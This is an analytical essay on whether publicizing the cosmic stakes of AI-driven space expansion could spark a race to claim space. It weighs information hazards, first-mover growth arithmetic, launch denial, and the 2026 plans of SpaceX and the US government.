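# Whether publicizing the cosmic stakes of transformative AI could provoke a race to claim space

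## What is at stake in space and why some hesitate to say so

Space governance is the law and policy of what states and companies may do beyond Earth. Most of it deals with satellites, debris, weapons in orbit and missions to the Moon. A few researchers also ask who will control the matter and energy of the solar system, and later of other stars, if artificial intelligence brings them within reach in decades rather than centuries. Many of these researchers want governments to agree on some form of restraint before anyone can start taking these resources. To persuade governments, they have to explain how much there is to gain, but the same explanation could tempt a government or a company to go and take it.

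Few people face this choice, and so far they have used their own judgment about how much to publicize the subject. *Space governance*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance and that probably fewer than five research it with the very long run in mind.

### How AI would open up space

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the pace of technology at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had helped prove a conjecture that had been open for over a century. But people still ran the mines, factories and launch sites.

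AI could make expansion into space possible by speeding up research and then industry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. On the trends of early 2025, the research effort that AI systems could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year. Extra hardware to run the models on contributed a factor of roughly 2.5, and models that cost less to run contributed a factor of 10. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers together, the total grows at close to the AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about a 600-fold rise in research effort, which they increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment. In their conservative scenario, effort rises ten million-fold, so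 they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that there is no agreement to slow down. The weak point is the 25-fold figure, which extends a trend to a level of ability that AI had not reached when they wrote. It also counts only thinking, which is just part of what industrial projects such as mines require.

Industry would be slower to take off. In the past, people had to operate the machines, so adding machines without adding people gave diminishing returns. If AI-controlled robots can do almost all skilled manual work, that limit goes away. Industry then becomes self-replicating, with machines that mine, refine and build more machines like themselves, so the stock grows exponentially. How fast it grows depends on the doubling time. Thirty doublings multiply the stock about a billionfold, which takes thirty years if it doubles every year and two and a half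 years if it doubles every month.

Such robots did not exist in 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They see two main barriers, control and cost. Control is largely a software problem, which abundant AI research would be well suited to solving. Costs tend to fall as production grows (solar panels have become more than 200 times cheaper per watt since 1976). MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, because people would still have to help build the first generation.

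None of this requires leaving Earth, and the early growth would presumably happen on the ground, but Earth has limited room for continued doubling. Launch costs are a shrinking obstacle to expanding into space. 80,000 Hours reports that the cost of lifting a kilogram into space has fallen from about $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and that SpaceX is aiming for around $10. An industry that can run on asteroid materials and sunlight would in any case need only its first machines from Earth.

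### The size of the prize

Energy is the simplest measure of what is at stake in space. The Sun radiates about 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts of this, or one part in 2.2 billion. That fraction is the area of Earth's disc, π*R*², divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance, 4π*d*², where *R* is 6,371 kilometres and *d* is about 150 million kilometres. Human civilisation uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, about a nine-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

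Almost all the rest streams away into space. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, would catch some of it. Even a swarm that intercepted only a thousandth of the Sun's output would gather about two million times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Sun's total output is about 2.2 billion times Earth's share, or roughly 2³¹, so a swarm that had already matched Earth's share would need about thirty-one more doublings to catch all of it, and it is doubtful that it could keep doubling for that long.

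The stakes are called "cosmic" because they extend to other stars. 80,000 Hours describes small, very fast probes that could build settlements and more probes from local material. Someone could launch many of them at once, and they might settle most of the places that anyone ever will, with little chance of reversing the decision. Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years, while stars will be able to support life for at least tens of thousands of times longer. Settling other stars is far more speculative than the wattage, which is ordinary astronomy.

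If industry in space grows exponentially, whoever starts first will be ahead for a while and might stay ahead. Researchers disagree about how large this first-mover advantage would be, but belief in it is enough to start a race to claim space, in which states and firms hurry to take resources because they fear that others will take them first. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "races to grab offworld resources" as a challenge alongside new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. 80,000 Hours is mostly concerned that if different groups rush to settle beyond Earth on their own terms, it will become much harder to get everyone to agree on anything later, such as banning a powerful weapon or taking time to reflect before an irreversible step.

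### What the law allows

Existing law would do little to prevent such a race. The foundation of space law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space. Article II prohibits "national appropriation" of outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.

*Star Wars* (2025), a report from the left-wing think tank Common Wealth, describes a dispute over whether Article II's ban binds private companies as well as states, and whether it covers mined ore as well as territory. According to the report, the usual reading until recently was that the treaty barred both states and companies from owning either, because private property traditionally needs a state to guarantee it. Common Wealth wants to defend that reading, so its account of the old consensus deserves some caution.

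A 2015 US law promotes the right of US citizens to recover space resources commercially, while disclaiming American sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have also passed space-resource laws. In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for civil exploration of the Moon, Mars and other bodies. The Accords state that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", and more than forty states have now signed them. China and Russia, as 80,000 Hours notes, have a joint lunar programme with a rival governance framework. A United Nations working group on the law of space resources is moving slowly.

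Under American law, a company may not own an asteroid but may own what it removes from one. That distinction works well enough for a few tonnes of metal, but it mostly disappears when self-replicating industry takes the whole asteroid apart. The Outer Space Treaty, the 2015 act and the Accords also do not cap how much material one actor may extract or how much sunlight it may collect. Such a cap would require a restraint agreement, meaning a treaty, law or norm under which actors hold back from taking or settling space resources, for a time or until conditions are met.

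The main reason for speaking up is the need to prepare early. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting early on a legal framework for property claims on offworld resources, and raising awareness of this and the other challenges so that decision-makers need less time to catch up when the decisions arrive. They argue that decades' worth of technological change could happen while legislatures and treaty conferences work at their usual pace, and that some agreements are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

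### True information that does harm

The case for keeping quiet uses a term from philosophy, "information hazard", which means a risk of harm from the spread of true information. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) observes that almost everyone favours spreading knowledge, then catalogues the ways in which this can go wrong. False rumours can also do damage, but they are a separate problem and need a different remedy.

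Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help, such as using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to facts that are already available. Bostrom imagines an adversary looking for ways to do damage. The adversary can't explore every possibility, so any public discussion that singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. He gives the example of defence against biological attack, where the better the defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. The fact that information is already public therefore does not fully justify repeating it.

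Different parts of the argument about space pose different kinds of hazard. A working design for a self-replicating asteroid miner would be a data hazard. The claim that someone could build a Dyson swarm within decades might be an idea hazard if it reached an official who had never considered it. Astronomy textbooks already give the Sun's output, so a speech about it can be an attention hazard at most. Wording can also create what Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, in which a vivid description stirs up states of mind that dry prose does not. "Whoever moves first inherits the Sun" is much more vivid than a ratio of wattages.

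The fit is imperfect because Bostrom's adversary wants to hurt somebody, whereas a state that races for asteroids need not wish anyone ill. He does allow for a milder form, in which one competitor's knowledge can harm another, as when a rival applicant knows more and gets the job. A race to claim space would do wider damage, since haste could lead to conflict or to a settlement that nobody can undo.

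Silence is also risky. Bostrom writes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Serious academics may also avoid discussing the colonisation of the galaxy because the topic surely attracts cranks and working on it makes them look unserious. The lack of expert discussion therefore doesn't show that experts have weighed the hazard and decided to keep quiet.

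Bostrom catalogued these harms without trying to estimate how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness. Calling the argument about cosmic stakes an information hazard therefore identifies a possible harm, but judging its size requires other evidence.

### Two arguments about whether to publish

People who work on space risks have already had to make this choice. One case began in the comments on *Cause X guide* (Savoie, 2019), which collected neglected problems that might deserve more effort. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. Ben Harack suggested technology for steering asteroids, which could protect Earth from an impact but could also let someone aim an asteroid at it. His small team had presented a poster on this at a conference in San Francisco and was expanding it into a paper. He thought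 the risk was probably smaller than the risk from AI. Part of the topic's appeal was that it could make the general idea of existential risk easier to grasp, since most people know what happened to the dinosaurs.

Another user found the topic worthwhile but asked whether publicizing it might do more harm than good. This user had never heard of the risk, doubted that they would ever have thought of it, and guessed that the same was true of most policymakers and scientists. They asked whether the team had consulted sensible people to guard against the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several people can release something alone, so the person who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone. The user also recalled an argument, very close to the worry about space, that public emphasis on an AI arms race could make one more likely.

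The team had thought about it for months. Someone replying on its behalf said it had consulted people who would hold it to account and had chosen every point on the poster with care. Some points repeated what Carl Sagan or the RAND Corporation had already explored at length, and others were new. The team had considered keeping silent about both kinds, but decided that the arguments were valuable now and would be more dangerous if they came out later. The questioner accepted this, having already looked at the poster and conceded that decision-makers were more likely to find out anyway than the questioner had first thought.

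Neither side of the exchange had evidence about what the relevant officials knew. The questioner reasoned from their own surprise, and the team pointed to earlier publications, which officials may not have read. The subject has been discussed publicly since then. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (SSSB stands for small solar system bodies), a later study of the same technology, even recommends more work on how to allocate space resources in a world with advanced AI.

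The second case concerns the Dyson swarm directly. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, argued in a post on the same forum that a single actor could take control of the long-term future by building a swarm before anyone else. The post gave a range of some decades for construction and deliberately left out a step-by-step plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who posts there as kokotajlod, asked where the confidence in that range came from.

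Stone answered that he had started from a 2013 paper by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, in which machines take Mercury apart for material. He had rebuilt their model, replaced Mercury with asteroids, moved the swarm much closer to the Sun, accounted for what it takes to refine the material, and changed the collectors' construction times. Most of his range rested on this work. He did not want to share it publicly because it was unfinished and because he was unsure how to handle the potential hazard of arguing that Dyson swarms are easier to build than people had thought. He agreed that, for now, readers should take the range as one person's subjective opinion.

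Kokotajlo did not think the material was hazardous at all. He thought anyone with the technology for a swarm would already be racing to grow their economy on Earth, so a better estimate for the swarm would not change what they did.

Stone's caution is understandable, but it is not obvious what it protected. By saying what he was withholding, he had already made the striking part public: a swarm may be easier to build than the published work suggests. If the danger lies in attention, that disclosure creates most of it. He kept the calculation private, but critics needed it to check the claim. Withholding it makes more sense if the model contains something a builder could use, such as a bottleneck or a more efficient sequence of steps. Even then, the builder would first need self-replicating industry, and anyone who had that could probably redo the calculation.

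### What the worry depends on

Both exchanges turned on matters of fact that the participants could only guess at. For a public message about the cosmic stakes to do net harm by provoking a race, three things have to be true:

1. The audience does not already know about the prize, or knows and pays it no attention.
2. Learning about it, or starting to attend to it, would make that audience race.
3. That race would be worse than what silence leads to.

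The worry depends on all three conditions. Harack's questioner began by assuming the first and then partly gave it up. Kokotajlo rejected the second. The defence of the asteroid poster rested mainly on the third, since the team compared publishing the idea with having it come out later, rather than never.

Someone who gave each condition even odds, assuming that the ones before it held, would put the chance that publicity does harm in this way at one in eight. That is well short of what would justify a presumption of silence, but it is hard to dismiss if the harm would be permanent. The odds also probably differ by audience. A space agency already planning a Moon base, a start-up that has raised money to mine asteroids and a voter who has never thought about either know different things and could act on the news in very different ways.

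The third condition is the easiest to get wrong, because a race could happen even if nobody publicizes the stakes. If transformative AI arrives, the governments and companies that control it can ask it what to do with the solar system. They may then suddenly learn how much there is to gain in space, when they already have the means to claim it and no agreement is in place.

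## How much of an advantage the first mover would have

Warning people about a race to claim space makes sense only if starting first would bring a lasting gain. A huge prize could still end up evenly split, so the size of the prize, which advocates usually cite, matters less than how fast industry in space would grow. Nobody knows yet how fast that would be.

### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose two actors build identical self-replicating industries in space, and the second starts later than the first by a delay *d*. Both industries double every *T* years. After *t* years the leader's industry has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) and the follower's by 2^((*t* − *d*)/*T*). Dividing the first by the second gives the leader's advantage:

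*r* = 2^(*d*/*T*)

The ratio *r* does not depend on the time *t*. While both actors keep growing, the leader stays *r* times as large as the other, though the gap in tonnes or watts widens every year. The ratio starts to matter for ownership when a resource such as asteroids runs out. If each actor keeps whatever it has reached by then, the leader's share is *r*/(1 + *r*).

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage from a one-year delay | Leader's share |
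|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.07 times | 52% |
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 53% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

The top row roughly matches today's space economy, which grows by about 7 percent a year according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). A year's delay hardly matters at that pace, but with monthly doublings it leaves the follower with almost nothing.

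The formula does not include the total amount of material available. If the solar system held a billion times more material, both actors would get about thirty more doublings, and their shares would not change.

The formula assumes that the follower never grows faster than the leader, which is a strong assumption over a long race. If the follower's doubling time is 10 percent shorter, it catches up after *d*/0.1, so a one-year delay takes ten years to make up. Growing from Earth's share of sunlight to the Sun's whole output takes thirty-one doublings. With that delay, a leader that doubles every year would be overtaken with two-thirds of the race left, but one that doubles every month would finish in under three years, before the follower could catch up.

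### The Mercury calculation

Stone's figures for a Dyson swarm go back to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which examines how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. The easier this is, the harder it is to explain why no aliens have reached us. One step in their scenario is to turn Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors, with each finished collector powering more mining. Starting from one square kilometre of solar panels, they calculated that Mercury would be completely dismantled in about 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four.

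According to Stone, 99 percent of the mining happens in those last four years. If that is right, the total mined grows a hundredfold in that time, doubling about every seven months. The project as a whole has a similar doubling time. Going from a square kilometre of panels to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings and about 36 years, including the time to finish the last collectors, so each doubling takes just under eight months.

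Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years in this model to turn mined material into working collectors. Each working collector powers the mining for many new ones in that time, so the swarm grows far more than twofold every five years. Stone has described the doubling time as essentially five years, but that is the delay between mining and use. With a doubling time of seven or eight months, a one-year lead would give the first mover about three times as much material as its rival, or three-quarters of the total.

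The details of this feedback loop matter a great deal in a contest between rivals. If the doubling time were fifteen months, a one-year lead would give the first mover an advantage of only about 1.7 to one. Armstrong and Sandberg remark that the details don't matter much, since any loop of this kind finishes the swarm in a few cycles. That is reasonable for a question about aliens, where a century makes little difference.

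Stone also calculated what it would cost to catch up. In his version the first mover's collectors grow about 80-fold in four years, so a rival who starts four years late needs about 80 times the original investment to draw level. In his illustrative figures, the first mover spends $500 million and the rival has to spend $40 billion. That is about 7 percent of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's $600 billion valuation of the space economy in 2024, and a government that thought it was losing the solar system to a rival could probably find the money. Stone's better point is that the latecomer might be unable to build and launch that much hardware in time at any price.

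A rival is also unlikely to do nothing for four years. Stone gives only about a 20 percent chance that anyone could disguise such a project, and even then the disguise wouldn't last long.

### What could make a lead permanent

A follower with a quarter of the Sun's output would still have more than 500 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. To control the long-term future, the leader would have to keep pulling further ahead or shut the follower out.

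It could pull ahead if growth itself speeds up. Forethought is a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, and in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether one country could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. Under ordinary exponential growth it could not, because the ratio between two countries growing at the same rate never changes. But once AI and robots can do the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Davidson models this with

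*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate in this equation rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so the bigger economy also grows faster.

If two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, the larger one will have 67 percent by the time its output has doubled. Its share will be 86 percent when its output has grown tenfold and 98 percent when it has grown a hundredfold. The equation eventually gives infinite output, which is impossible, but the lead gets very large well before then.

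Davidson thinks a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, since otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. Harder still, the leader would have to stop others from copying its technology while its own companies competed to sell it abroad. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

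Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* debated this condition at length. One, who had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, argued that people copy at human speed. If AI lets the leader advance a hundred times faster than normal, he or she said, a rival that spends months taking a product apart will end up with an obsolete design. Davidson replied that the rivals would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. He granted that a six-month lead in AI could be very large for a while. But he thought AI software would eventually stop improving so quickly, and the laggards could then catch up if industry still had years of growth ahead of it.

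Much of their disagreement is about how quickly industry would double. Davidson said it was hard to know whether physical capital would be doubling in under three months so early on. A six-month lead would give the leader 1.4 times as much industry as its rival if industry doubles every year, four times as much if it doubles every three months, and 64 times as much if it doubles every month.

Davidson's argument about space doesn't depend on such fast growth. A country that is far ahead in technology will normally lose its lead once technology approaches its limits and the others catch up. But if it has 90 percent of world output when expansion into space begins, and takes 90 percent of the solar system, the others will have only a tenth of the resources even after copying all its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent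 of the solar system, which would require a winner-takes-all effect.

### Shutting rivals out

The most direct way to keep a lead would be launch denial, where an actor that has already left Earth stops others from following. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse asks whether an actor could do this by filling Earth's orbits with debris. He is more worried about satellites than rockets, because a satellite spends years among the debris while a rocket leaving Earth passes through in minutes. He therefore expects that even a fairly severe accidental build-up would add very little to the cost of leaving Earth.

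Moorhouse is somewhat more worried about someone releasing debris deliberately, particularly if they already had a self-sustaining base elsewhere. But they would have to launch thousands of tonnes of it, which is hard to do quickly or in secret, and rockets could carry better shielding. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a shorter version of the research, describes the extra weight as big but manageable. In the LessWrong discussion of the debris research, Moorhouse said the threat had turned out to be "much less of a big deal" than it first seemed, though there may be better ways to block launches without using debris.

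The United States may soon be in a position to try. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed why SpaceX could give the country around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to stop others from catching up. Parrack expects it to build the capability to do so but refrain from using it. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites.

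A lead in launch capacity would matter even if neither side blocked the other. If both sides used all their capacity to start an industry in space, a side with 99 percent of the total would start with 99 times as much industry as the other. That equals about six and a half doublings, or a head start of six and a half years if industry doubles every year. On these assumptions, launch capacity would matter more than starting a year earlier.

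But the American lead is less solid than you would think from the 99 percent figure. *Space Race in the 21st Century*, from the US think tank SCSP, reports that China launches more rockets a year than the United States if you exclude launches for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that SpaceX carries out five of every six American launches. So the lead mostly belongs to one company, and its growth depends on one new rocket, Starship. Putting data centres in orbit would be a much simpler project than claiming space, but Forethought's *will we put data centers in space* argues that even this depends on Starship cutting launch costs to about $100 a kilogram or less.

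The podcast also covered advantages of arriving first, such as scarce orbital slots, more chances to iterate, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. If practice and local material shorten the leader's doubling time, a follower will find it harder to overtake by growing faster. Stone mentions an effect that could instead help the follower. Collectors close to the Sun shade those farther out, so a latecomer with a better design could build inside the leader's swarm and take its light. He uses this to argue that several owners might not be able to share the Sun stably, but it is just as much a problem for whoever built first.

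### The contest might end on Earth

Stone himself doesn't think space is the likeliest place for one actor to win. He divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages:

1. control of Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines;
2. control of the solar system, through a Dyson swarm;
3. control of the galaxy, through travel to other stars.

The competition moves to the next stage only if nobody has won the previous one. Stone guesses that the first stage settles about 70 percent of the long-term future and the second about 30 percent. The third settles almost nothing, because whoever controls the Sun's energy could stop anyone else from leaving for the stars. These are one person's rough numbers, but if they are about right, a race for the solar system probably isn't what decides the long-term future.

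Kokotajlo raises the more serious objection that anyone able to build a swarm would already be racing to grow on Earth. He agrees that a one-year gap would be decisive, but argues that this is why there won't be one, since waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Stone replies that while stronger powers were busy on Earth, a weaker one might switch to space, perhaps because it already had mines and factories there or was willing to make an investment that others thought absurd.

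Suppose one actor leaves for space now, while another stays on Earth for an extra year and puts everything into its industry there. If industry doubles every year in both places, the second actor can send up twice as much a year later and will then have as much industry in space as the first. So a head start in space helps only if industry grows faster there than on Earth, or if there aren't enough rockets to send the larger load. Early on, industry would probably grow faster on Earth, which already has suppliers, power grids and roads.

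Energy use on Earth can't keep growing exponentially, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) models the effect of this heat on an Earth-like planet where energy use keeps growing exponentially. Human energy use would reach one percent of the sunlight that arrives at Earth after only six or seven doublings, and would equal all of it after about thirteen. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, but they can't collect more light than arrives. If energy use doubled every year, then after roughly a decade it could keep growing only by expanding into space.

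A decade may be enough to settle whether one power pulls decisively ahead. In the example with two blocs, the larger one had 98 percent of world output once it had grown a hundredfold, which is between six and seven doublings. Davidson made a similar suggestion to Stone, that there may be so much room for growth on Earth that accelerating growth would produce a winner before anyone needed to expand into space. If it doesn't, several powers would reach the limits of growth on Earth at around the same time, with large industries and strong reasons to watch each other's launches.

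### Nobody has built the machines

The best estimate of how fast automated industry could grow is for Earth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to estimate how fast that economy could grow if robots did all the work and nearly all output went into further growth. Binder found that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If half of output went to people instead, it would double every 20 months. Binder also concludes, consistent with the formula, that a two-year head start over a rival in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production.

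That growth rate applies only once the robots and automated factories are in place. Binder writes that current AI is not close to doing all human cognitive work. Even if AI could do all of it today, the economy would take several years to double its production for the first time, because the factories and machines haven't been built yet.

Nobody has comparable data for space. An asteroid has no air, roads or neighbouring suppliers, so I expect the first doublings there to take longer than on Earth, though AI-designed methods might make later ones much quicker. Armstrong and Sandberg set out to show what physics permits and assume only that humans could have AI and self-replicating machines within "the next few millennia", so they don't settle the question. Another reader of Stone's post likened the gap between today's small, poorly funded research groups and the factory his scenario needs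 to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. This reader thought that closing the gap quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, and that nobody could keep such an effort secret.

### What an advocate can honestly say

An advocate of early restraint can say without hedging that even a thousandth of the Sun's energy output is about 20 billion times what humanity uses now. The estimate of the first mover's share is equally safe if stated with its condition. If industry in space doubles every year, an actor that starts one or two years ahead of an equal rival could end up with between two-thirds and four-fifths of whatever goes to the first to arrive. Probably the best-supported claim is Davidson's, that a country which already dominates the world economy when expansion begins could keep that dominance permanently. This claim doesn't depend on monthly doublings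 or a secret project, but it does assume that other countries would let the resulting division stand.

The claim that whoever goes first gets everything is much harder to defend. A head start of a year or less would have that effect only if industry doubled every few months and rivals failed to copy the leader, outspend it or stop it by force. This could happen, but nobody has shown that it is likely. Stone thinks construction of a swarm could start between 2035 and 2060, but that depends mainly on when transformative AI arrives, so advocates who repeat the range should present it as Stone's guess.

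An accurate account of the first mover's advantage is less dramatic than a winner-take-all one, and may be less likely to provoke a race. A government that expects to get a third of the solar system if it comes second has less reason to hurry than one that expects to get nothing.

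## What governments and companies already know and say

How a government would react to a warning about the cosmic stakes depends partly on what it has already heard. Another article would tell officials little if they have known about the stakes for years, but it could be how others first learn of a contest they might lose. In 2026 one company told regulators and investors that it hopes to harness the Sun's full power, while governments competed for a much smaller prize, mostly on the Moon.

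### Four steps from interest to action

The argument about space has several parts, and an actor can accept some without the others. This scale separates them:

1. Value: the actor thinks that resources in space are worth a great deal.
2. Speed: it thinks that AI could make it possible to use them quickly.
3. Lasting lead: it thinks that whoever starts early could stay ahead.
4. Action: it has spent money or changed the law because of these beliefs.

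Actors don't always take the steps in order. A government can pay for a Moon base out of rivalry without having any view about AI, so a large space budget doesn't prove that the government accepts the rest of the argument.

"A great deal" can also mean very different amounts. The consultancy McKinsey thinks the space economy could reach nearly $1.8 trillion by 2035, according to *The New Space Race*, an explainer from Harvard's Belfer Center. That would be less than 2 percent of today's world economy. Someone who expects an industry of that size agrees that space is valuable, but is not thinking on the scale of a Dyson swarm.

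### SpaceX has already said most of it

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, for permission to launch up to a million orbital data centres. These satellites would run AI on solar power. SpaceX described them as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", a line the FCC quoted in *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). On the scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, a Type II civilisation can use all the energy its star gives off.

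A few days later Elon Musk, who founded and controls SpaceX, announced its merger with his AI company xAI. He wrote that the mission was now to make "a sentient sun" (Fortune, 2026). In the same memo, which Universe Today also quoted, he predicted that orbital data centres would pay for "self-growing bases on the moon", a civilisation on Mars and eventually expansion to the universe. Factories on the Moon would build AI satellites, and an electromagnetic launcher would send 500 to 1,000 terawatts of them into deep space each year.

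A thousand terawatts is about fifty times the power humanity uses now. Musk wrote that this plan could harness "a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power", but adding a thousand terawatts a year would take nearly four billion years to reach 1 percent. To get there in any reasonable time, the factories would have to multiply, and 1 percent is about thirty-two doublings from the first thousand terawatts. Either Musk was speaking loosely or he is counting on self-replicating industry, and "self-growing" suggests that he has at least something like it in mind.

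Musk also thinks about how fast such a project could improve. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* reports that he announced in February 2026 that SpaceX, which had aimed at Mars for most of its history, had switched to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon. That might take less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than twenty. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days but for Mars only every 26 months, so engineers can learn from each attempt much sooner.

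SpaceX told investors much the same. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June prospectus for its share offering, calls space "the largest economic frontier in human history". It gives Kardashev Type II status as an ultimate aim and lists asteroid mining and energy production on the Moon among the company's future markets. It also claims a "compounding competitive advantage", because cheaper and more frequent launches create new businesses, and says that only SpaceX can solve orbital computing at scale in the near term. These claims are about beating other companies at rockets and satellites, and do not imply that whoever reaches the asteroids first will keep them.

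SpaceX had good reason to talk up its future when selling shares, but it also had to list its risks, and it admitted in its prospectus that asteroid mining and lunar manufacturing do not exist today. It values the markets it could sell to at $28.5 trillion, of which $26.5 trillion is AI and $370 billion, little more than 1 percent, is its space business. The investors who put up $75 billion, as reported in Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026), could have bought the shares for the AI and the satellite internet alone. The offering spread the idea of harnessing the Sun very widely, but it is weak evidence that many people believed the idea.

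SpaceX's own spending is similarly hard to interpret. The company spent about $3 billion developing its Starship rocket in 2025. Any plan to industrialise the Moon would need Starship, but so do SpaceX's next internet satellites. In the first quarter of 2026, more than three-quarters of the company's capital spending went to AI, presumably almost all of it for data centres on the ground.

Others doubt the schedule. Robert Zubrin, a longtime advocate of settling Mars, called Musk's claim about a lunar city "nonsense", and The Space Review suggests satellite factories on the Moon could still be decades away. Musk expects space to be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years, but Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* says orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, assuming transformative AI doesn't arrive first.

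Musk has thought about what there is to gain in space, which matters more here than whether he is right about the dates. He holds enough of SpaceX's voting shares to decide most matters by himself, so his beliefs shape the company's plans far more than a typical chief executive's would.

### The queue for orbits

Several other companies want to put data centres in orbit. Shi and Christensen (2026) surveyed the plans in *To ODC or not to ODC*, a paper for the Secure World Foundation, which promotes the sustainable use of space. By May 2026, four American companies had asked the FCC to approve nearly 1.16 million satellites, when about 15,000 were active in orbit. SpaceX asked for a million, Blue Origin (Jeff Bezos's rocket company) for 51,600, and two smaller firms, Starcloud and Cowboy Space, for 88,000 and 20,000.

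These applications are the closest thing so far to staking claims in space. The FCC normally considers rival requests for the same frequencies together, requires a bond from the operator and sets launch deadlines, which makes it harder to hoard frequencies. SpaceX asked it to waive all three requirements. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC approved the whole constellation on 25 November 2026. The FCC still set deadlines, but they are lenient. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the million by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Its American competitors are still waiting for an answer.

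Orbits may be the scarcest resource. Most of the planned constellations would use orbits that follow the line between day and night, where a satellite gets almost constant sunlight. The satellites would send most of their data by laser, so they would need few radio frequencies. Shi and Christensen point out that existing rules focus on radio interference and may not deal adequately with physical crowding. They warn that approving such a large constellation without thorough analysis could restrict access for later operators.

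Some companies seem to act on the belief that arriving early pays off, but the orbits they want are only a few hundred to two thousand kilometres up. Filing an application is also much cheaper than building a constellation, and experts at an S&P Global webinar cautioned that the SpaceX and Blue Origin filings might not reflect what the companies deploy.

Blue Origin cited economic competitiveness and "insatiable" demand for AI in its case to the FCC. Bezos has argued for years that heavy industry should move off Earth, so he already thinks space is valuable. Google is working with the satellite company Planet on Project Suncatcher, whose reference design has only 81 satellites. A company could pursue either project just for cheap solar power.

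Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, mused on a podcast in July 2025 about moving data centres off Earth into a Dyson sphere (another name for a Dyson swarm). The remark shows that he knows of the idea, but it is not evidence of a plan to build one.

### What the American government is racing for

President Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring American Space Superiority" on 18 December 2025. *Trump signs sweeping executive order aimed at 'ensuring American space superiority'* reports that the order presents dominance in space as vital to national security and prosperity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches a New Age of American Space Achievement* (2025) says the order aims to return Americans to the Moon by 2028 and, by 2030, to have the first parts of a permanent outpost in place and a nuclear reactor ready to launch to the lunar surface. In March 2026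 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced a $20 billion initiative to build the outpost. The Belfer Center describes its one clear goal as beating China back to the Moon.

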